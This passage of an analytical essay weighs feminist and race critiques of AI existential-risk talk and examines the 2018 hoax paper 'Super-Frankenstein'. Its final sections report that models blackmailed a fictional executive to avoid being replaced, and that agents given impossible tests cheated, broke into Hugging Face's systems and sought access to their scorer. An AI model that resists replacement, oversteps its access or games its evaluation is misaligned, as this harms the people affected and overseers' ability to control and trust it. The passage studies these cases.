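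Gebru and Torres have a better argument, which does not depend on eugenics. Engineers can test a bridge or a translation program because they know what it is supposed to do. Nobody can test a system that is supposed to do everything, so calling it safe has no clear meaning. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build systems for defined tasks. An AI-risk researcher who wants to halt work on superintelligence could endorse the same recommendation.

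The philosophical part of this argument concerns what counts as an existential risk. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, notes that research on such risks attracted money from the technology industry in the first two decades of this century, and argues that Bostrom's founding definition reflects the industry's values. Under that definition, humanity could fail by never reaching technological maturity, so a fair and sustainable society that chose to stop inventing things would belong in the same category as a nuclear holocaust. Ahmed et al. (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, object that if a danger must threaten the whole species to count as existential, nothing that happens only to Black people can qualify, however bad it is.

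Both objections to the definition are fair, but the fear of AI does not depend on it. Someone who has never thought about the far future can oppose extinction because it would kill eight billion people, including everyone in the groups that AI harms now. The definition matters more when an institution uses it to decide what to ignore. The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which commit them to add safeguards or stop when a model becomes capable of causing certain kinds of catastrophe. Ahmed et al. found that most of these frameworks contain no trigger for racial or discriminatory harm, so they do not require a company to act if its model systematically disadvantages Black applicants for housing. The company may still check its models for bias under some other policy, and discrimination laws still apply to it.

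Another difficulty for the priority claim is that powerful men do not share one worry. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist", and that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said that "we should not resist succession". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom critics often place among the TESCREAL billionaires, listed talk of existential risk among the enemies of progress in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023).

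Ahmed et al. would not find this surprising, because they think the threat of apocalypse gives believers a reason to build superintelligence first, so that people who fear it and people who want it belong to the same movement. This describes several company founders well, but it is too flexible as a general theory because it treats a man who warns about AI, a man who mocks the warning and a man who wants AI to replace him as evidence for the same thing.

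### White crisis and a new Cold War

Syed Mustafa Ali, a computing lecturer at the Open University, made the argument about race in "'White Crisis' and/as 'Existential Risk'" (2019). He built on the work of Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion who had noticed how much predictions about AI resemble Christian stories of apocalypse and salvation, but he thought Geraci had left out race. "White crisis" is Ali's term for the recurring alarm among white people that they are losing their dominance, and he argued that existential risk from AI expresses the same alarm in technical language. Describing the threat as one to "humanity" lets people avoid discussing which part of humanity has been in charge. He called this a strategy for keeping white power when others contest it, though he allowed that it might be merely rhetorical.

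Ali's evidence is a long history of religious and racial ideas, which can explain why a story appeals to people but not whether they would have worried without it. Governments outside the West also share the worry, or have at least signed a statement of it. China, India, Nigeria and Kenya were among the countries that joined the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, which warned of potentially catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI. Ali could answer that weaker states often adopt the language of stronger ones, but he would then need some way to tell which states are actually worried.

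*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* takes a related idea from the sociologist Stuart Hall. Hall and his colleagues argued that when a society is unstable, the state and the press exaggerate some visible threat to direct public anger at it. The American war on drugs is one of the paper's examples. The comparison fits AI only partly, because the targets of such panics have usually been people with little power, whereas the fear of superintelligence is about the products of some of the richest companies in the world.

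Neda Atanasoski is a feminist scholar of race and technology. In *Surrogate Humanity* (2019), she and Kalindi Vora argued that the dream of machines that free people from drudgery hides the workers, many of them women and people of colour, who keep the machines running. She has also connected talk of annihilation by AI with a new Cold War. Such talk could encourage that rivalry. If people believe AI is powerful enough to destroy us, a government can present getting it before China as prudent and treat objections about wages or surveillance as luxuries.

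Carol Cohn found the same kind of exclusion among nuclear strategists. This is probably the most plausible of the claims about legitimacy, since politicians do talk about a race with China, but they also do so for commercial and military reasons. Fear of annihilation has also led governments to cooperate, as when the Cold War powers agreed to limit nuclear tests.

### Five newspaper articles and 81 papers

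Critics often say that the press gives powerful men's predictions too much space. Horváthová (2025) tried to examine this in British newspapers in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation from the London School of Economics. She searched a news database for articles on AI as an existential risk published in the six months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. She found 423 articles, of which 196, from 33 newspapers, were relevant. She chose five of these for close reading, picking different kinds of newspaper and attitude until further articles seemed to add no new themes.

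She used critical discourse analysis, a method for studying how language reflects and maintains power. For each article, she looked first at the wording, then at who had produced it and whom it quoted, and finally at how it fitted into wider society. The same few people, such as Musk, Sam Altman and Hinton, appeared repeatedly. All of the articles' sources were men from the global north, and one of the few women to appear did so because someone had misused her picture. Only one article, an opinion piece in the Guardian, really questioned the motives of the people giving the warnings.

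Horváthová writes that her politics are left-wing and that she began the project because she already thought the news focused too much on distant apocalypses. Five articles cannot show how often newspapers quote women, and she did not count the sources in the other 191. She sometimes overstates connections, for instance by calling the Future of Life Institute Bostrom's, although he did not found it. A larger study she cites, of British coverage in the first eight months of 2018, found that a third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities. This supports her complaint about industry but does not address the sex of the sources.

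One of Horváthová's findings counts against the idea that fear of extinction distracts from present harms. The articles usually mentioned extinction briefly, in a quotation from a famous person, and then moved on to jobs, privacy, disinformation or the Scottish economy. She thinks this leaves readers with a sensational impression and no explanation. It also means that journalists were using extinction to introduce the present harms that critics want them to cover.

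Bareis and colleagues looked for the same imbalance in 81 academic papers, selected from 233 search results. At least two of the three researchers read each paper to identify what it took for granted. Their most important finding for the priority claim is that nearly all the papers ignored the conditions under which companies make AI. The papers rarely discussed who owns the data centres, where the chips come from or who pays. They described AI as an agent that improves by itself.

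The review also criticises putting numbers on the danger. One paper estimated that language agents could reduce the chance of a catastrophe to roughly 0.05%, and another proposed 5% as the most risk anyone should accept. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures, which nobody can check, turn authors into experts and create pressure to act. They borrow the phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have compared with the ones we have.

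This is a good criticism of many of the papers. It is a weaker criticism of the field, because AI-risk researchers have published much of their work in books, on blogs and as preprints, which the search excluded. The omission of ownership matters a great deal to when a superintelligence might arrive and who would control it, but makes little difference to whether a system with the wrong goal would resist correction once built.

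Bareis and colleagues argue that public attention is limited, so resources spent on one future "inevitably" come from some other problem. But alarm about AI can also interest people who had paid no attention to it before, and the review did not measure which effect is larger.

### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this argument in "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms", published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. They then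 said how worried they were about various dangers.

The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants were much more concerned about these immediate harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they saw.

This is the best evidence available against the most common version of the claim, that stories about killer machines make the public forget everything else. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Distraction Argument and find it in a 2023 editorial in Nature, among other places. But participants in the experiments read only a few headlines, which is not like living through years of coverage. Like the Reuters/Ipsos poll of US voters, the experiments also measured what the public worries about, not what editors print, foundations fund or parliaments pass.

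The evidence on lawmaking is patchier and mixed. Bareis and colleagues cite California's SB 1047 as a bill that critics accused of steering policy towards speculative threats. The bill, which the Center for AI Safety helped to draft, would have required safety testing of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it ignored whether a system was making decisions in high-risk settings. In California, at least, fear of catastrophe did not prevent action on ordinary harms. In the month before the veto, Newsom had signed 17 other bills on AI, many of them about present problems such as sexual deepfakes. A year later he signed SB 53, a weaker law on catastrophic risk, and within days the state's new rules against discrimination by automated hiring systems took effect.

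The critics have better evidence from Britain. The government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, when fear of extreme risks was at its height. In February 2025 it renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias. The government thus openly ranked other risks above bias, as the priority claim describes. However, the announcement emphasised crime and national security more than superintelligence, so it does not show that fear of a takeover caused the change.

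In the United States, AI safety and AI fairness lost government support together. Wired reported in March 2025 that the government had removed both terms from its instructions to scientists working with its own institute. Vice President JD Vance had opened his speech at the Paris AI summit that February by announcing that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Bareis and colleagues say that Vance's friendship with investors such as Andreessen helped to move existential risk to the centre of American policy, but policy moved in the opposite direction.

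In October 2025, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, promised $500 million over five years for Humanity AI, their initiative to make AI serve people and communities. The sum is large and came after two years in which extinction was constantly in the news, but the pledge alone doesn't establish how much these foundations, or others, would have given without that coverage. A proper test would follow donors and grant applications over time, and no such study seems to exist.

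### When a warning is profitable

The priority claim often comes with an accusation of bad faith. Noema observes that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligent systems are building them. Burrell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever Receding Horizon of the Future*, compares the technology leaders who sign statements about extinction with the Wizard of Oz, who told people to "pay no attention to the man behind the curtain". Burrell argues that by saying the power lies in the machine, these leaders draw attention away from the wealth and power they expect to gain from it. A letter to the Financial Times, which Horváthová quotes, accused AI companies of shouting "fire" in an empty theatre and then turning up with the fire engine.

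A warning can be true even if the people giving it profit from it. Companies that sell smoke alarms benefit from the fear of fire, but fire is a real danger. AI companies' interest is a good reason to give their word less weight, and the critics would have won the argument if that word were the only evidence for the danger. But the case for AI risk rests on reasoning that anyone can examine and experiments that outsiders can repeat, and many of the people who make it do not sell AI.

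The companies' behaviour also fits the accusation badly. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. If fear of extinction mainly helped them escape regulation, or write rules that keep out competitors, they should have welcomed the bill. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill on the safety of the most advanced models. A critic can reply that companies like talk of extinction for the prestige it gives their products, and dislike it only when it turns into law. That may be right, but it gives the critic a reason to support laws on catastrophic risk.

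### The hospital algorithm

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that the greatest risks in the history of technology have come from the people who control it. Those risks and the feared risk of runaway machines can have the same cause. For example, the designers of software that many American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care wanted to find the sickest people, but they had it predict how much each patient would cost. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients with the same illnesses, the software rated them as healthier than they were. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues calculated in 2019 that removing this bias would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

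Crawford would rightly see this case as discrimination built into a machine, and an AI-risk researcher would rightly see it as a King Midas problem, in which a system pursues the goal it was given rather than the one people intended. Obermeyer could find the mistake because he obtained the data, and the developer could correct it because the software did nothing to stop anyone. AI-risk researchers worry about making the same kind of mistake with a system that would stop people from correcting it.

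The usual names for the two camps hide this. Calling discrimination a "near-term" problem suggests that it will soon end and that anyone who cares about it is short-sighted. The "long-term" label for loss of control suggests that it is decades away, which few of the people who worry about it still believe.

Several remedies would help both groups, such as letting outsiders test systems before release, making companies report accidents, protecting employees who speak up, and holding developers liable for damage. Protection for employees would have helped Gebru in 2020, and employees worried about extinction have asked for it since. Other work helps only one group. Research on whether a model is deceiving its testers would not help a defendant in Florida, and a fairer courtroom program would not make a superintelligence easier to switch off. Even if the public can worry about both dangers,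 a funder who has to choose between those two projects still faces the critics' question of whose danger comes first.

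## A hoax paper that combined the arguments

The construction, projection and priority claims usually come from different people. The best-known paper to argue for all three, "Super-Frankenstein and the Masculine Imaginary", is a hoax. The British writer Helen Pluckrose, the philosopher Peter Boghossian, then at Portland State University, and James Lindsay, a mathematician by training, sent it to the journal Feminist Theory in 2018 under the name of Stephanie Moore, a scholar they had invented. Although the paper is not evidence of what feminist scholars believe, the hoaxers built much of it from other people's sincere work.

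### Twenty papers in ten months

Lindsay and Boghossian had already fooled one journal in May 2017, with an article that blamed the idea of the penis for climate change. The journal had lax standards and charged its authors a fee, so the hoax revealed little about gender studies, as they later admitted. In *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship*, Pluckrose, Lindsay and Boghossian (2018) set out stricter rules for their second attempt. They would aim for ranked journals, never pay to publish, and confess if an editor or reviewer asked whether a paper was a hoax. They called their targets "grievance studies", meaning fields such as gender studies and critical race theory, where they thought political complaints had become more important than truth.

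The hoaxers started each paper from an absurd or unethical conclusion, then cited real scholarship and distorted it to make it seem to support that conclusion. The AI paper started from the idea that superintelligence is dangerous because people are programming it to be masculinist and imperialist. They wanted to see whether a journal would publish "dense and incoherent" theory that treated whiteness, maleness, science and reason as oppressive.

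Feminist Theory replied on 17 July 2018. In the letter, which Boghossian and colleagues reproduce, the journal told "Dr. Moore" that two experts had reviewed the article, thought it a strong piece and suggested minor revisions, and it invited her to submit a revised version. The only comment beneath the letter was "Please reduce word length and bring in line with journal requirements." The hoaxers list the paper as awaiting a decision after its first round of review, and it was still unpublished when the project ended that October.

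The project ended early because of a different paper, about "rape culture" among the dogs in Portland's parks. A Twitter account that exposes weak scholarship drew attention to it in July 2018, and reporters could find no trace of its author or her institute. On 2 October, the Wall Street Journal broke the story and the hoaxers published their own account. They gave this tally for the 20 papers:

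- **Accepted:** 7, of which 4 had appeared online and 3 had not yet come out.
- **Still in play:** 7, of which 2 were awaiting a decision after revision, 1 was under its first review, and 4 had run out of time before the hoaxers could submit them again.
- **Abandoned:** 6.

The AI paper seems to be one of the two awaiting a decision. The hoaxers estimated that, with more time, journals would have accepted at least 10, and probably 12, of the 20 papers.

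The text now available may differ from the one the reviewers read. In a Finnish journal, the sociologist Mikko Lagerspetz (2020), who studied the project's published correspondence, points out that the hoaxers released only the final version of each manuscript, although some had changed a good deal. The AI paper's references give 17 July 2018 as the date the author last visited the websites, which is also the date of the journal's letter, so the public text is probably a revision. The argument is unlikely to have changed much, since the journal had asked only for cuts and changes to fit its house style.

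### The paper's argument

The hoaxers took their main term from Luce Irigaray, a feminist philosopher and psychoanalyst. An "imaginary" in this sense is roughly the stock of images and assumptions through which people understand themselves and the world. Irigaray thought that the dominant one was masculine. It values whatever is single, fixed and logical, and leaves women to describe themselves in terms that men have chosen. The hoaxers add that it would be too simple to oppose one feminine imaginary to it, so they ask for many. Without the jargon, their argument goes like this:

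1. Modern science and technology express the masculine imaginary, which silences women and other excluded groups.
2. AI absorbs this outlook from the data it learns from and from the male-dominated laboratories where people build it.
3. A superintelligence would improve itself in pursuit of mastery, discard every other way of thinking as an error, and so make the outlook permanent.
4. Solving the control problem would not help, because people who try to control a machine teach it to dominate.
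5. Powerful white men sense what is coming. They see that a machine with their own attitudes could treat them as they have treated others, "and they are afraid".
6. A machine made without empathy would turn on its makers, as Frankenstein's creature did.
7. Before anyone builds a superintelligence, AI researchers should therefore make room for feminist theory, emotion and many kinds of knowledge.

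The hoaxers make the priority claim in passing. They complain that AI safety research has largely excluded feminist theory, and quote John Giannandrea, then Google's head of AI, who considered biased data the real safety question. They reconcile the construction and projection claims by treating the men's guilty fear as an accurate forecast.

### Borrowings, distortions and inventions

The step about data is the most solid. The hoaxers cite a 2017 article in Science by Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan, which showed that software trained on ordinary text picks up human stereotypes. They quote Judy Wajcman on engineering as a culture in which men take pleasure in mastering technology, and Alison Adam on the narrow idea of knowledge behind early AI. Their reading of *Frankenstein* comes mostly from Bruno Latour, who blamed Victor for abandoning his creature, and Suparna Banerjee,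 who blamed a science that left out feeling. All of these writers were sincere, but the hoaxers themselves added the claim that a machine would seize power because of its makers' masculinity, which neither Adam nor Latour had argued.

They treated other writers less fairly. They quote Steven Pinker's remark that stories of AI takeover project an alpha-male psychology onto intelligence. Pinker was attacking the fear, but they present the remark as something he has "admitted". In the next paragraph they list him with Nick Bostrom and Roman Yampolskiy among the thinkers "concerned about AI risk", although he argues against that concern in the short essay they quote.

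The hoaxers pun on the word "singularity". Writers such as Ray Kurzweil borrowed the term from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or the usual description breaks down. The hoaxers take it to mean singleness. They say that researchers use the word because a superintelligence would remove all plurality from itself, and they propose a "multiplarity" instead. But a million superintelligences that disagreed about everything could still bring about a singularity in Kurzweil's sense.

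The step about self-improvement contains a subtler mistake. In the hoaxers' account, the machine pursues mastery and supreme intelligence for their own sake because masculine programmers gave it those goals. But under instrumental convergence, it would have a reason to seek greater intelligence whatever its final goal, even if its programmers had no interest in mastery.

The word "control" causes the most serious confusion. The hoaxers quote a definition of the control problem, then switch to the control that men have exercised over women, and colonisers over the colonised. There may be a real connection, because a company that controls a superintelligence could use it to control everyone else. But that would be an argument about who controls the superintelligence, and would not show that a machine nobody can switch off is safer, or that people who install an off switch are teaching the machine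 to rule them.

The hoaxers also change the plot of *Frankenstein*. They contrast a superintelligence, which nobody could destroy, with Shelley's monster, who "was able to be destroyed, after all". In the novel, nobody destroys him. Victor dies first, and the creature leaves across the ice, promising to burn himself on a funeral pyre. The real ending would have served their argument better, because Victor never regains control of his creation.

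Some of the steps have no source. The hoaxers write that white men are creating AI because they are losing confidence in their ability to control women and minorities, and claim that this is "easily read" in research on AI risk, but give no example. They suggest that men may want machines to replace disobedient wives, or to be sons who will carry on a dying order. They say that a machine open to many points of view would have to be irrational at its core, though a logical program can store and compare conflicting opinions. Their only evidence for the claim that engineers have mainly used machine learning for masculine purposes such as war is a 1999 report on a military planning tool.

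### Torres, then and later

Among AI-risk authors, the hoaxers relied most on Phil Torres, who now publishes as Émile P. Torres. They cite one then-unpublished chapter by Torres more than a dozen times. In the passages they quote, Torres expects a future in which almost anybody could threaten humanity's existence, and sees a solution in a "friendly supersingleton", a single world government run by a well-disposed superintelligence. It would end wars, repair the environment and watch everyone all the time. Torres compares this surveillance to an "Ultimate Panopticon", after the prison Jeremy Bentham designed so that a guard could see every inmate.

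The hoaxers reasonably object that such a ruler might make most people happier while neglecting minorities, and that nobody could then remove it. Their worry about losing plurality is relevant here because "singleton", unlike "singularity", does refer to a single authority. But the objection doesn't depend on a theory of the masculine imaginary, and many AI-risk researchers would also refuse to give one system permanent power. The hoaxers treated Torres as typical, which made an unusually drastic proposal look like the aim of the whole field.

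Torres, whom the hoaxers presented as a voice of the masculine imaginary, soon turned against the circles in which the idea of existential risk had developed. In 2021 Torres published essays in Current Affairs and Aeon attacking longtermism, arguing that concern for vast numbers of possible future people could make the suffering of people alive today seem unimportant. Torres came to accuse those circles of serving powerful men, and later work with Timnit Gebru on the TESCREAL movements made Torres one of their best-known critics.

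Torres's change of mind does not vindicate the hoax paper, because Torres came to object to an ethical theory and its historical links with eugenics, while the hoaxers had objected to "linear" thinking. It also does not settle whether the earlier arguments about superintelligence were sound. Someone who thought them good in 2018 would need more reason to reject them than the fact that their author later joined the critics.

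### The summary and the text

In their summary of the paper, the hoaxers write that AI "needs to be programmed with plural and irrationalist knowledges and given control over humanity". Elsewhere they describe the proposal as filling a superintelligence with ideological nonsense "before letting it rule the world". A reader who knows only these descriptions would conclude that two experts in feminist theory had not objected to a machine dictatorship.

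Contrary to the summary, the paper concludes that "It is not, then, a superintelligent instrument of 'control' that we need", and calls for combining "the empirical with the empathetic". It asks researchers to think about their own biases before trying to build such machines. The proposal that a machine should govern humanity comes from Torres, and the hoaxers spend several pages criticising it. The rest of the summary is fairer. The paper does say that AI is learning masculinist values and that white men fear being subordinated, and it does ask for a place for the irrational. An earlier draft might have gone further towards machine rule, but the published version does not.

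Cole (2023), in *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair*, found similar mismatches in the most famous of the other papers. The hoaxers said one paper recommended making white students sit on the floor in chains, but in the text, teachers invite students to wear light chains if they wish. They also said the dog-park paper recommended training men like dogs, but they had written in it that the training was "purely metaphorical". Cole, who did not discuss the AI paper, thinks the hoaxers misremembered their own work while hurrying to prepare their announcement, though he admits this is speculation.

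Exaggerations of this kind affect what the project can prove. The project tested whether editors and reviewers would support papers that advocate what Cole, in *The Grievance Studies Affair; One Funeral at a Time*, calls "ludicrous" ideas. Such a test works only if the ludicrous idea is in the manuscript. The reviewers of the AI paper can fairly be blamed for missing its factual mistakes, but they can't fairly be blamed for approving the proposal because, as far as anyone can now tell, they never saw it.

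### What the hoax shows about peer review

The reception was so divided that al-Gharbi (2018), in *Sokal Squared Grievance Studies Hoax*, compared the affair to a Rorschach test. "Sokal Squared" refers to the physicist Alan Sokal, who published a deliberately nonsensical article in a cultural studies journal in 1996. Spruce, Breslow and Ojeda (2018) placed the hoax in a longer history of attacks on the study of gender, sexuality and race. But Pinker wrote to Portland State University in support of Boghossian when it investigated him for research misconduct.

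By Lagerspetz's count, the hoaxers wrote 19 manuscripts and submitted them 28 times. They received 21 final decisions, of which seven, or one-third, were acceptances. Lindsay later put the number of submissions at 48, apparently including early failures that the project's website leaves out. That would make the acceptance rate about 15%.

The journals that accepted papers also had lower impact factors, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's recent articles. They averaged 0.891, compared with 1.583 for the journals that refused. Feminist Theory reported an impact factor of 1.268 in its letter, between the two averages, so the AI paper does not clearly fit the pattern of weaker journals accepting papers that stronger ones reject.

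Lagerspetz also argues that the hoaxers were partly testing their own ability to learn. Editors rejected many of their manuscripts without review, but 11 went to reviewers, who wrote 37 reports averaging 1,037 words and suggested 97 works to read. The hoaxers followed this advice until their papers no longer looked amateurish. They say they learned within a few months that obvious hoaxes did not work. If someone follows expert advice conscientiously for long enough, it becomes hard to say when the result stops being a hoax and becomes an ordinary paper with a strange thesis.

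This defence of the reviewers does not work well for the AI paper, whose author received eleven words of advice. The other common defence, that reviewers have little chance of detecting invented data, fits the dog-park paper and several others in which the hoaxers used it. The AI paper contains no data, and a reviewer could have caught the mistake about Pinker by checking the reference. Experts in Irigaray may not have known what Kurzweil meant by a singularity, in which case the editors should have found someone who did. Reviewers can usually write to the editor in confidence, so these two may have said more than the hoaxers saw.

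The brief comment might mean only that the reviewers were busy. A scholar in one of the targeted fields argued in Times Higher Education's *What the ‘grievance studies’ hoax is really about* that the affair revealed more about working conditions in universities, where pressure to publish has increased the number of submissions. That could explain a careless review in any discipline, and the project's main weakness is that it had no control group. The hoaxers would have had to send equally bad papers to journals in other fields to show that feminist journals are unusually easy to fool. They would also have had to send the feminist journals equally bad papers with unwelcome conclusions to show that politics was the reason.

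The political scientist Yascha Mounk thought this objection missed the point because the hoaxers had never promised a statistical comparison. In his view, they had set out to show that one could publish nonsense in respected journals in these fields, and seven acceptances showed it. He also noted that the sociology journals they tried had rejected every paper, which suggests that some fields were better at spotting nonsense.

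Mounk is right that one black swan proves that black swans exist, but the hoaxers claimed more than that. A comment on their behalf on an LSE (2018) blog maintained that there is "something particularly wrong" in grievance studies, while allowing that other fields have problems too. That claim implies a comparison with other fields, which the project did not make. The sociology rejections are only a rough substitute, because the hoaxers did not send matched papers to both kinds of journal. The AI paper does not count among Mounk's seven, because no journal accepted it. At most, it shows that one journal was ready to move a badly flawed paper forward after what looks like a superficial review.

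### Why bad faith settles nothing

The flaws in the hoaxers' argument do not show that its conclusion is false. If a medical journal printed a hoax article claiming that cigarettes cause cancer because tobacco carries the spirit of colonialism, the journal would look foolish, but smoking would be no safer. The hoaxers chose a conclusion they considered absurd and accepted any argument for it, so their paper is a poor sample of what a serious defender of the construction claim could say.

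The paper cannot support the thesis either. It was written to mock that view, so it does not count as testimony for it, and the journal's praise is evidence about the journal, not about machines. Sincerity matters most when readers have only a writer's word for something. If Carol Cohn had made up her year among nuclear strategists, her account would lose most of its value. The AI paper reports no observations of its own, so readers can check each step of its argument whether or not anyone believed it. The claim that AI picks up human prejudice holds up because research supports it, while the claim about men's secret motives remains a guess.

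Pointing out that a sincere argument sounds like the hoax also doesn't discredit it. Syed Mustafa Ali's argument about "white crisis" is close to what the hoaxers wrote as a joke, but it would have the same weaknesses if "Stephanie Moore" had never submitted anything.

No AI-risk researcher seems to have published an answer to the paper, which isn't surprising, since it never appeared in a journal and the hoaxers did not believe it. An answer would mainly have to address the claim that people who try to control a machine teach it to dominate, because that claim, if true, would make the researchers' own work part of the danger. The hoaxers offer no evidence for this claim about how AI systems learn, but researchers can test such claims by training models and seeing what they do.

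## What trained models show about goals and learned human patterns

Since the hoaxers wrote their paper in 2018, researchers have learned a good deal about how training goes wrong. They usually explain harmful behaviour by goals or by imitation. A system with a goal may do harm because it helps complete a task, like Stuart Russell's robot that disables its off switch to deliver coffee. A system may also imitate the tyrants, crooks and fictional robots in the human writing it learned from.

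If goals cause harmful behaviour, it should appear mostly when people or rules stand in the way of a task. If imitation causes it, the behaviour should change with the training text, and a model should sometimes act like a villain even when it gains nothing. Both explanations can be true of the same system, since a model may learn from text which goals to pursue. Imitation matters more to the construction claim, because text is the most obvious way for masculine attitudes to get into a language model.

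### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025, Anthropic published a study of what it called agentic misalignment, in which a model deliberately does harm to reach a goal or avoid being replaced. Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several companies access to the email of a fictional firm. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. In the main version, the model also had a goal that conflicted with the firm's new strategy. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of trials, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

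When the researchers removed both the goal conflict and the threat of replacement, the blackmail nearly disappeared, as the goal explanation predicts. But many models still resorted to blackmail when the emails indicated that the replacement would pursue the same goal. A system that had only that goal would have had little reason to object to such a successor. The models may have picked up an aversion to being replaced from human writing, which often describes people who don't want to die or lose their jobs.

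The result is hard to interpret because the scenario resembles a thriller, with an affair, a deadline and a machine that has access to the evidence. A model trained on thrillers may have just continued the story. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55.1% of the trials where its written reasoning treated the situation as real, but in only 6.5% of those where it called the situation a test. This suggests that the model was doing more than playing along with an obvious exercise. It could still have been imitating fiction, because a character in a thriller also treats the situation as real.

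### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was unscripted. It arose from an OpenAI test of how well its agents could break into practice targets, in which each agent was supposed to use one specified flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets could not be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another through a shared software store.

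METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research, reading the agents' messages and written reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of those agents joined the attack. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers. But in their reasoning they assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject improperly obtained answers, so they looked for information about the scorer. OpenAI had set up no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

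METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Getting information about the scorer, or access to it, was an apparent motive for 97 of them and the main one for about 60. Finding a solution or records of other attempts was an apparent motive for 89, and helping other agents for 21. METR had to rely on an AI model to sort these motives and did not have time to check its work carefully. METR also noticed that the model tended to adopt the agents' point of view, so it may have made their motives look better than they were.

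Even with this caveat, the attack is strong evidence for the goal explanation. The agents broke into another company's computers because they were trying to pass a test, and in their reasoning they often acknowledged that this was outside the task. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators did not report any wish among the agents to rule over people.

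The agents' cooperation is harder to explain by their individual tasks. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail, so that others could learn from the result. An agent that had already seen an answer improperly had little to lose, because it assumed the scorer would fail it anyway. The theory of instrumental convergence predicts this behaviour, since survival was useful to the agents only while they could still succeed. But others shared discoveries that did nothing for their own scores, and wrote that they did so for their peers. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which may be the reason. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

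This cooperation complicates Steven Pinker's suggestion that AI might develop "along female lines" and solve problems without wanting to dominate. The agents divided up the work, warned one another of danger and apologised for false alarms. They also carried out a large attack, which their cooperation made larger. They only occasionally showed Hugging Face the same consideration, as when one agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it thought the email would be manipulative. The search of the records found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

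The attack was not an isolated case. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. The count includes only incidents that someone noticed, so it doesn't show how often agents misbehave.

### How stereotypes get from text into models

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text. If "she" often follows "the nurse said that" in the training data, predicting "she" reduces the model's errors, so the model can learn the association without anyone intending it.

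Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan, whose work the hoaxers cited, measured such associations in 2017. They used an earlier kind of software that had processed hundreds of billions of words from the web and represented each word as a list of numbers, so that words people use in similar contexts had similar numbers. They scored each first name as follows:

score = average similarity to career words − average similarity to family words

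A name with an average similarity of 0.30 to words such as "salary" and 0.20 to words such as "wedding" would score 0.10. Men's names scored higher than women's by 1.81 standard deviations, a very large difference. The strength of the software's association between an occupation and women also had a correlation of about 0.90 with the share of women in that occupation in the United States. The software had therefore learned a real pattern in the labour market, but an employer who used it to rank applicants could help to preserve that pattern.

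Later models have had further training to make their answers polite and even-handed, and their remaining biases don't all favour men. *Harsher on Male?* (2026) compares models' responses to conflicts in which either a man or a woman is at fault, on measures such as punitive wording and sympathy. Responses to men and women differed at every model size. If a model is harsher towards men, it does not obviously treat them as the norm, though a feminist critic could reply that models may excuse women because of an old belief that women are not fully responsible for what they do.

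*Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) had ChatGPT write 40 stories about a character of each specified gender and 40 about a "person" of unspecified gender. The model called the person "she" in 22 stories and "he" in 15. The difference is too small to prove a preference for women, but it is not what you would expect from a model that takes men as the default. The stereotypes were in the plots, including one in which a woman faced "a sea of gender-based obstacles that sought to erode her confidence".

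Models can also give sexist answers without sexist training examples, so removing such examples may not prevent the problem. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that were fine-tuned, or given a little extra training, on examples that were acceptable in their original context. The models then carried the behaviour over to contexts where it was wrong, and their rate of unacceptable answers on gender equality rose from between 0.6% and 3.4% to between 29.2% and 51.1%.

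These studies show that models inherit human patterns, including patterns about gender, as one would expect from Alison Adam's critique. None of them measured whether specifically masculine patterns make models more likely to resist control or seek power.

### Insecure code and evil characters

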